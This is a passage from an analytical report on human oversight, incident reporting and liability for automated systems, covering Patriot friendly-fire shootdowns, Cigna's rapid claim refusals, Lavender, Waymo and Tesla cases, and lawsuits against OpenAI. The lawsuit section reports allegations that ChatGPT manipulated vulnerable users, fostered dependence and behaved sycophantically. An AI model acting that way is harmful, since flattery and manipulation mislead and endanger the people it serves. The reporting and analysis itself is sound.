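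The crew had little other information. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had apparently failed without warning the pilot. The battery had no codes loaded for a second, simpler identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

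After the first case, commanders ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. In the second case, radar interference produced a false missile track. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers "to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor found no missile, locked onto a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

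Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The officer had the authority to stop the system but didn't know, or forgot, what his order would do. Commanders had added the standby step to improve human oversight, and taking the system out of standby triggered the launch.

Trusting the system was also dangerous because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles. The crews also wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft. That is only about one in 20,000 flights, but it is two of 11 engagements, or 18%, which the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A crew told only that the system is nearly always right would not expect almost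 one in five of the targets it engages to be friendly.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, though it judged the missile defence a substantial success because no attacking missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. More control also slows the response. After the second shootdown, Patriot crews needed the Air Force's permission for every shot. In Hawley's view, this practically removed the system from combat, because missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. He accepts automatic operation against mass missile attacks but thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise such systems reliably. He writes that the result with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

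### Reviews that take seconds

An insurer can take longer than a minute to review a claim, so any shortage of time is its own choice. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software that the US health insurer Cigna uses to compare the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims using PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

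Former employees said the doctors signed off refusals in batches without opening patients' files. If so, more time would not have helped much, because the doctors also lacked information. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a doctor would seldom have learned of a wrong refusal. One patient, himself a physician, appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer reversed it seven months after the test.

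Cigna called the coverage riddled with errors. It says PxDx only matches codes, involves no algorithms or AI, covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and most patients owe nothing extra if their claim is refused. Cigna also says a physician individually reviews each mismatched claim, in groups of up to 50 (Becker's, *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*).

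These points make the harm look smaller and fairly correct the idea that a computer was refusing surgery. But they don't explain how a doctor can individually review a claim in 1.2 seconds, whether or not the software counts as AI. No court has settled the dispute. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge let part of a lawsuit proceed. Under the schedule in the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), arguments over whether the lawsuit can become a class action run until March 2027.

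The reports about Lavender, the Israeli system that lists suspected fighters, concern far graver decisions and rest on weaker evidence. One of the unnamed intelligence officers quoted by the Israeli magazine +972 said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender*, 2024). The figure is one person's account of his own practice, but the reporter maintains in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that for many months this was the only check on a target's identity.

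Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, reports that the officers also said Lavender was about 90% accurate and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people, though he could not verify their accounts. If 90% means that one name in ten was wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not fighters. Checking that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker whose phone contacts resembled a fighter's. To catch that mistake, the officer would have needed other evidence and time to read it.

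The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

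Both accounts could be partly true, because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) says the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Records of how long each review took and how often analysts rejected a name would resolve much of the disagreement. An assessor should ask for the same two figures about any system whose output a person supposedly checks.

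### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxis have no safety driver, but their operators employ remote staff. When Waymo's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a remote assistant camera views and a question, such as whether a road is closed. The assistant answers or suggests a path but does not normally steer or brake. The software continues to drive and can reject the suggestion. Remote staff can also talk to passengers and send someone to collect a stranded car.

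This works well for a car standing still in front of an unusual obstacle, but it can't prevent an imminent collision. Suppose the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and an assistant who is already watching needs two seconds to understand it. At 25 mph, the car travels about 25 metres in that time, more than twice the distance it needs to stop. In practice one assistant serves many cars, so probably nobody would be watching the car at that moment.

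Remote assistance also depends on the car requesting help. If the software classifies a stopped school bus as parked with high confidence, an assistant may never see the bus. Remote assistance therefore works well when the software is uncertain, but it is poor at catching errors made with high confidence, such as the one that led a Cruise car to pull over with a woman underneath it.

A problem that affects many cars at once can also overwhelm the staff who help them. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, about eight assistants are busy, so a team of 20 is more than enough. But if a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 400 cars ask for help at once, the last of them waits 20 minutes. Something similar happened to Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout caused a surge of requests and some cars held up traffic while they waited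 for an answer. An assessor should ask how long cars wait on the worst day as well as on average.

### When nobody is watching the chat

A private conversation with a chatbot usually has no overseer at all, so companies use three partial substitutes.

Crisis referral is the simplest option. When a user mentions suicide, the chatbot gives a helpline number. The user gives up almost no privacy, because nobody else reads the chat, but has to decide whether to call. Referral also works poorly for delusions, because a man who believes he has discovered faster-than-light travel doesn't think he is in a crisis.

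Parental alerts bring in someone who knows the user and may be nearby. OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT in September 2025 for parents and teenagers who link their accounts. An alert that arrives within hours can still help when harm builds up over weeks. But a teenager can avoid the alerts by opening another account, and adult users have no equivalent. Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and an alert could endanger them or lead them to stop confiding in anyone. A company could reduce this risk by telling the parent that the teenager may need help without passing on what the teenager wrote.

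Human review of flagged chats comes closest to real oversight, but it also intrudes most on users' privacy. By the earlier estimate, about 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If software flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other 1.2 billion users, reviewers would read the chats of about 13.6 million people a week, 88% of whom would not be planning suicide. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% would still expose the chats of 1.2 million people who were not. At five minutes each, the remaining 2.8 million cases would require nearly 6,000 full-time reviewers, and a company that hired far fewer would have to review cases as quickly as Cigna did.

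The reviewer's options are also limited. She can close an account or contact the police, but she can't sit with the user, and a police visit can frighten someone who is already paranoid. Users who know that strangers may read their chats might also say less about suicide, which would make review less effective. Review seems justified for a narrow set of cases, such as an explicit plan to kill someone, if the company tells users about it in advance. For gradual harm, changing how the chatbot replies is a better first step, because it protects users without anyone reading their messages.

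### Green's critique and the reply to it

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the requirement legitimises flawed systems. An agency can justify adopting a dubious risk score on the grounds that an official will make the final decision. If the score then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

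Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision, and present evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm. The public would then get a say. The argument also applies beyond government, to the EU AI Act's duty of oversight and to demands for meaningful human control of weapons, because a rule can require a human overseer without ensuring that any of the four conditions is met.

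Bad oversight is a reason to design better oversight, and some recent trials support this. The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues (2026) added to ChatGPT's advice helped doctors, giving them information and a reason to disagree. The software in Sweden's breast-screening trial, whose final results appeared the same year, helped radiologists use their time by letting them concentrate on the riskier mammograms.

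Neither result shows that an ordinary official can oversee a risk score. The radiologists were specialists who could examine the image themselves, and the doctors were working on written cases. The Nigerian health workers saw patients in person and were still poor at separating good advice from bad. These results fit Green's proposal quite well, because he objects to untested oversight, and the successful designs had been tested in a trial.

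Agencies and companies could run a small version of such a trial. An insurer could slip 50 plainly wrong refusals into its doctors' queue and pay those claims whatever the doctors decide. If the doctors caught none, the insurer could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than about 6% of such errors. Armies can run similar tests in simulators. Hawley reports that the US Army added situations like those of 2003 to its Patriot training, and that crews in later tests still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script. When overseers fail a test like this, an assessor should judge the system as if it had no overseer.

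## Deciding who is liable and how harm gets reported

Someone injured by an AI system can't claim compensation unless she knows the system was involved. The victim of a robotaxi crash knows at once, but a patient whose doctor relied on bad software may never find out. A claimant also needs someone to sue and enough evidence to win. Both are hard to find when a chatbot causes the harm and nearly impossible to find when a weapon does.

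### How regulators hear about crashes

Most US data on robotaxi crashes comes from reports required under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies only to the companies NHTSA has named, and covers crashes on public roads in which the driving software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

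A company must report a crash within five days of hearing that someone died or went to hospital, that a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or that an airbag opened. For automated vehicles, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes involving automated vehicles go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. These deadlines apply even if the company learned of the crash from a news story or lawsuit it hasn't verified. Failing to report fully and truthfully can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million.

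The order also counts crashes that an automated vehicle contributed to without touching anyone. The crash in which a pickup truck fell from the road near the Golden Gate Bridge should therefore be reportable, even though Waymo's safety comparison excludes it. But a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything doesn't trigger a report. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the burden on companies. It left the order's terms unchanged and said it planned to turn them into a regulation. Without a regulation, the order expires in April 2028.

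The order works less well for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but need an attentive driver. Most of these cars are privately owned, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company whose cars send back detailed data can therefore look less safe than one whose cars send none. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 version of the order for no longer requiring a report when the only result of a crash is that a car with driver assistance needs a tow.

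Even a company that knows what happened may not report all of it. Cruise's early reports about the woman in San Francisco left out that its robotaxi had dragged her. In 2024 the company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the omission and paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. It also settled with the woman, so no court decided how much Cruise was to blame.

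### The Benavides verdict

The best-known US verdict on driving software concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, rather than an automated vehicle. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides Leon was a third party, unlike the victims in earlier Autopilot cases.

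McGee settled, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The plaintiffs mainly argued *design defect*, meaning that the whole model was unreasonably dangerous, even if the factory built this car correctly. Florida courts use two tests for this, set out in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. In a pre-trial order, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of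 Florida (2025) held that meeting the first test was enough, so the plaintiffs didn't have to find another car that would have braked in time.

Their expert argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Tesla had said its steering feature was for highways with a centre divider, but this road had cross traffic and no divider. The car could tell what type of road it was on, and Tesla already blocked the feature when the driver's seatbelt was unfastened. The judge let the jury hear this evidence. She excluded the expert's opinions about poor driver training and unfinished "beta" software because he hadn't supported them.

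Tesla says McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that software which brakes for objects outside the lane may also brake for nothing and cause a rear-end collision. That is a fair objection to the claim that the car should have braked, but it doesn't answer the argument about unsuitable roads. That argument's weak point is causation, since McGee might have paid more attention without Autopilot or might have reached for his phone anyway.

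The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut the total from about $243 million to $170 million.

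Victims also depend on data that the defendant holds. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Few such disputes reach a jury. In September 2026, for example, Tesla settled on confidential terms a case over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine (凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)).

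A claim against a robotaxi company should be simpler because there is no driver to take two-thirds of the blame. The victim could argue that the design was defective or that the car drove less carefully than a reasonable person would. Waymo's low overall crash rate wouldn't excuse a particular crash.

### Decision support: a doctor between the software and the patient

Suppose a hospital's software gives a patient a low sepsis score, his doctor decides not to start antibiotics, and the patient dies. His records show the doctor's decision, but his family may never learn about the score.

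US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals must report such deaths within 10 working days. Individual doctors have no federal duty to report, and the rules don't cover software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

These rules depend on somebody suspecting the device. People notice when a scanner produces a blank image, but a wrong score looks like any other score, and a resulting death may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 FDA reports about devices that use machine learning. They traced 93% of the events to the device and 7% to how people used it, but the events involving use were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Reports may therefore be scarcest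 for the main hazard of decision support, a person acting on bad advice.

If the family does find out, it could sue the doctor, the hospital or the vendor. To win against the doctor, it must show that a competent doctor would have acted differently and that the patient would then probably have survived. The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, and may have been careless itself, for instance by installing the software without testing it on its own patients. The vendor can argue that the doctor made the final decision, and its contract may require the hospital to cover the cost of claims.

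A single wrong score is also weak evidence of a defective design, since even an excellent sepsis model misses some cases. The family would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have flagged this patient, or that the vendor misled the hospital about how often the software fails.

The law may also give doctors a reason to agree with software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults to judge hypothetical doctors. Participants judged a doctor who accepted an AI's advice to give standard treatment more leniently than one who rejected it. Doctors got no similar benefit when they rejected advice to give unusual treatment and gave standard treatment instead. If real jurors think the same way, a doctor has little legal incentive to resist a wrong recommendation.

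People who lose a benefit can usually appeal the decision itself. They only need to show that the decision was wrong, which is easier than proving that the software was defective. But each person has to appeal separately, and an official who trusts the software's score may reject the appeal. In the Dutch childcare affair, the government promised each wronged family at least €30,000, but only years after many had fallen into debt.

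### The lawsuits against OpenAI

When a user dies, the chatbot company may not know about the death, even though it has a record of the whole conversation. The family may not know about the conversation until someone opens the chat history. Chatbots have no equivalent of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, so lawsuits are one of the main ways the public learns about these cases.

Many of the claims against OpenAI are now before the San Francisco Superior Court in a coordinated proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but keeps them separate. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of lawsuits at 33 on 1 December.

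Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October, all based on unproven allegations. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

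Other cases concern medical advice. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

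As in the Tesla case, the plaintiffs say the product's design was dangerous. Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT exploited users' vulnerabilities to make them dependent on it. To win on this theory, a plaintiff would have to identify the features that caused the harm, such as sycophancy or weak safeguards for teenagers, and in some cases show that a safer design was feasible. OpenAI's admission that its April 2025 update was sycophantic could help, but only if the plaintiff used that version.

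In November 2025, OpenAI answered an earlier San Francisco lawsuit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. It said he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that he had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The misuse argument seems weak if OpenAI could foresee that teenagers would ignore the terms. The repeated referrals are better evidence for the company, but they don't excuse dangerous replies elsewhere in the same conversations.

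To prove causation, a plaintiff has to show that a chatbot can cause this kind of harm and that it did so in this case. Research has not established how often chatbots cause psychosis or suicide. A civil court can find causation without a population-wide rate, but it needs a reason to think that the user would otherwise have lived. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib's father said that "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a flourishing life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. That suggests an intense preoccupation, but doesn't show whether the preoccupation came from ChatGPT or from his son.

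The epilepsy claim has a much clearer mechanism, because cutting anti-seizure medicine can cause fatal seizures. The parties are more likely to dispute whether ChatGPT wrote the schedule, whether the woman followed it, and what her doctors had told her. If the records support the parents on these points, causation could be easier to prove than in any of the cases about delusions.

OpenAI also can't escape liability by arguing that ChatGPT acted on its own. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

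OpenAI's answer in the Raine case also relied on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for content supplied by others. The law is an awkward fit for chatbots because they write their own replies. Chatbot companies can also argue that the US Constitution protects those replies as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared to accept this argument at an early stage of a suicide case against Character.AI. She let product liability claims about the app's design proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, which left the constitutional question open.

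The Habib case could test that distinction. A publisher would not normally be liable for a book arguing that life is suffering. The family's best argument is probably that ChatGPT raised the subject unprompted and kept adapting what it said to a 15-year-old, which a book can't do.

The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so its case is easier to make. But penalties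 usually go to the state, so the families might receive nothing even if the state wins on every claim.

### Weapons and the responsibility gap

Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills the passengers. The army that launched it has the logs, but the survivors may not know whose drone it was. States must investigate suspected war crimes, but no treaty requires them to publish a report on every mistaken strike.

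International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a soldier or software picked the target. If a strike was unlawful, the state owes reparation. The victims' government usually has to bring the claim, because national courts rarely let individuals sue a foreign state over its military operations.

An older case shows how long this can take. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which had a computerised air-defence system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, but a US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996, after Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.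 People decided to fire in that case, but relatives of someone killed by an autonomous weapon would face the same obstacles.

Under the criminal law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fit autonomous weapons, because software can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander himself committed a crime by activating the weapon, which usually requires proving intent or at least knowledge.

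Some philosophers think this leaves a *responsibility gap*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harm caused by machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for choices they couldn't predict, or commanders for targets they didn't choose, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be accountable for deaths.

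One reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. If he sends a drone into a town knowing that it will flag about 100 civilians as targets, he can't excuse himself by saying he didn't choose which ones. This is convincing when the error rate is known, but less so if a drone that produced almost no false alarms in thorough tests then attacks a bus because of an unusual paint pattern, since perhaps nobody acted wrongly.

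Another reply is that war already involves deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as when a well-made shell has a faulty fuse. Sparrow could answer that an army shouldn't choose a weapon that makes such deaths more common. Rebecca Crootof's proposal in *War Torts* (2016) would avoid some of this dispute by making states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime. That seems sensible. Requiring commanders to learn a weapon's error rates could close much of the gap in blame, but victims would still need compensation.

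### What the EU directive changes for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive left the status of software unclear. The revised one covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

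The directive also extends how long a manufacturer is responsible. Previously, a company could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It now remains liable for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A system already on the market may come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

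Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company can then try to prove otherwise. These rules would have helped the plaintiffs in Florida who were told that Tesla's crash data did not exist.

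| Application | Does the directive reach it? | Main difficulty for the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | Yes | Showing that the software, and not another driver, caused the crash |
| Decision support | Yes for physical or psychological injury, no for a refused benefit alone | Showing that the advice was defective and changed the decision |
| Chatbot | Probably, for death or a medically recognised illness | Showing that the chatbot caused it, and that the claim isn't only about information |
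| Autonomous weapon | On paper, since arms have no general exemption | Getting an EU court to hear a claim about a strike abroad and apply EU rules |

The chatbot row is uncertain because, under the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for a mistake in an e-book. A chatbot company could argue that a bad medicine schedule is also just information. The software probably counts as defective if it produces dangerous schedules, but courts will have to decide.

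The directive doesn't cover a doctor's negligence or a government's wrong decision, which national law still governs. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned the proposal in 2025.

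## The rules each application already has

Liability matters once someone has been hurt, but governments can also act earlier. They can require approval before anyone uses a system, demand evidence that it is safe, order it out of service, and control changes to its software. They do all four for some medical software and some of the four for robotaxis. They do very little for chatbots before release, and armies largely approve their own autonomous weapons.

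### Cars: self-certification, permits and recalls

No US federal agency approves a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA tests a sample of cars afterwards. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but none tests whether software can handle a whole journey. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has also invited developers to submit safety self-assessments. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), these are voluntary, companies tend to send general descriptions, and NHTSA doesn't approve or comment on them.

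NHTSA's main power is the recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. For a robotaxi, the fix is usually a software update, which needs no federal approval. The company may have installed the update before filing the recall, as Waymo did with its school-bus recall (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)).

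States decide who may operate self-driving vehicles on their roads. Arizona asks mainly for written assurances, while California requires permits. On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted much stricter rules. A company must now test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public. Ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each test stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case covering at least 14 subjects. The DMV evaluates the safety case and may use outside experts. To grant a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

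The mileage requirement can only screen out very bad systems. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A robotaxi with the same rate would average 0.38 injury crashes in 100,000 miles and have a 69% chance of none. A robotaxi with twice that rate would still have a 47% chance of none. Autoware.Universe, which crashed about once every 330 miles in tests, would crash about 300 times over the same distance. For systems between those extremes, approval depends on how well the DMV's staff can judge a safety case.

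In California, a self-driving car company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation. A modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. An ordinary bug fix for the same cars on the same roads probably doesn't require one, so the state mostly controls where and how the cars operate and leaves routine updates to the company.

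The new rules also require better data. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the DMV used to learn about stranded robotaxis from social media and news reports. Companies must now report each stranding, including how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. This last detail should help the DMV spot common-cause failures. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

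The DMV's powers to intervene have changed too. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's robotaxis were blocking emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV thought either step too drastic and persuaded the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now impose limits, such as on the number of cars, the hours they run or the types of road they use.

### California bars Waymo from freeways

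Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix. Five similar events happened on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

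Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo again restricted freeway driving on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The update was meant to make the software better at recognising construction zones, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also allowed remote assistants to do more if a car got into such a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, though *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the Bay Area had to wait until about the end of July.

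The problem came back in the autumn, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

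On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. It said the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones where people were working, posing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November and covers both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (MyNewsLA (2026), *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). Waymo can still use surface streets, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

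The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still offered rides on surface streets everywhere it operated. On 19 November it filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet.

One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. It has no permanent fix yet, so its interim remedy is to keep its vehicles off freeways. Waymo did something similar for flooded roads earlier in the year, when it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a fix. NHTSA told the company to amend the flooding recall report because it didn't describe a final remedy.

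The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision involving a Waymo that was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished installing the update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

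It is hard to tell how much the June update helped. Waymo's June report lists at least 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the new recall lists 11 incidents in 40 days. If Waymo drove many more freeway miles or passed many more construction sites in the autumn, the rate may have fallen a lot, but Waymo hasn't published figures that would show this. A count of incursions per closed lane encountered would be more useful than these totals.

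Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It also points to its low crash rate, but that rate covers surface streets and doesn't measure how safe its cars are around road workers on a freeway. A better objection to the order is that freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so moving trips off them could slightly increase the total number of crashes. Still, the order seems reasonable, because the same failure had recurred after a recall meant to fix it and the people most at risk were workers standing in the road.

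To get the order lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrective actions work. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV saying that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Federal recall law did not require Waymo to show this in June, when the company could decide for itself that the update was good enough.

### Approval in the UK and under the UN regulation

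The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a car can legally count as self-driving. The car must be able to drive safely and legally without a person watching over it. The Act requires the government to set safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". That is stricter than the average-driver benchmark Waymo uses. But regulators have no crash rate for careful drivers, so they will have to rely partly on judgement.

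Each authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives. If a software update means the car no longer passes the test, that company must fix the problem, and the government can fine the company or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

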